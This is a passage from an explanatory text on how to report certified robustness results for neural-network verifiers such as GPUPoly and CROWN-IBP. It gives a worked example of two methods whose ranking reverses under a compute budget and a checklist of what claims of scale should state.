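Certified accuracy shows when a method's bounds are loose, which a score based only on the dataset does not. Müller and colleagues ran both GPUPoly and CROWN-IBP on an MNIST network with 88,000 neurons and ordinary training. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, GPUPoly certified 88.9% of test images and CROWN-IBP certified none, though CROWN-IBP was almost 900 times faster.

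The difference between the two methods can nearly disappear on some networks. On one trained with CROWN-IBP, they certified 93.4% and 93.3% of images at a radius of 0.3. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that networks that differ only in their random starting point can also have very different certified robustness.

Certified accuracy is hard to interpret without the radius and the number of images tested. In the GPUPoly table, the ResNet18 trained against attacks has a certified accuracy of 64.8% at a radius of 1/500, which is about half a brightness step and too small for the largest-dataset criterion. The ResNet18 with certified training has a certified accuracy of 26.8% over all 1,000 images, or 72% over the 372 it classified correctly.

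### Two methods whose order reverses

If method A certifies 30% of ImageNet images at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, and nobody has used method B on anything larger than CIFAR-10, then A ranks first by largest dataset. Another measure would give each method the same computer and 10,000 seconds to certify 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at the same radius.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest dataset | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
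| Time per CIFAR-10 image | 50 s | 2 s |
| Images tested in 10,000 s | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of tested images certified | 60% | 45% |
| Certified accuracy over all 1,000 images | 12% | 45% |

B now ranks first. A would catch up after 37,500 seconds and reach 60% after 50,000, so A is the better choice for someone with a day of computing and B for someone with three hours. The form of the time limit also matters, because A would certify no images under a cap of 10 seconds per image.

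### What a claim of scale should state

- **The dataset, input size and scaling of the inputs.** Veriphi's 23,840 inputs do not match its own description, and a radius of 0.05 has no clear meaning for its logistics data.
- **The radius and norm, preferably with results at several radii.** The 1,021-second timing for GPUPoly comes with no radius. Several radii also allow a basic check, which exposed Veriphi's rising MNIST figures.
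- **The exact property and type of guarantee.** PROVERO accepted radii at which an attack succeeded, and Veriphi's proofs may not cover all 821 decisions.
- **The network's size, training and clean accuracy.** Training changed GPUPoly's median time on a ResNet18 by a factor of about 23,500, and without clean accuracy nobody can interpret Veriphi's 94%.
- **The number of examples, how the researchers chose them and the denominator.** Veriphi's largest test had ten problems, and 268 certified images can mean 26.8% or 72%.
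- **Separate counts of proofs, counterexamples, timeouts and errors.** The tools that König and colleagues tested solved most CIFAR-10 problems by finding counterexamples, and many of the failures were software errors.
- **The time limit, hardware, peak memory, and both average and median times.** GPUPoly and DeepPoly compute equally tight bounds at very different speeds, and a median hides the few images that take far longer.
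- **The number of training runs.** A result from one random starting point may not hold for another.
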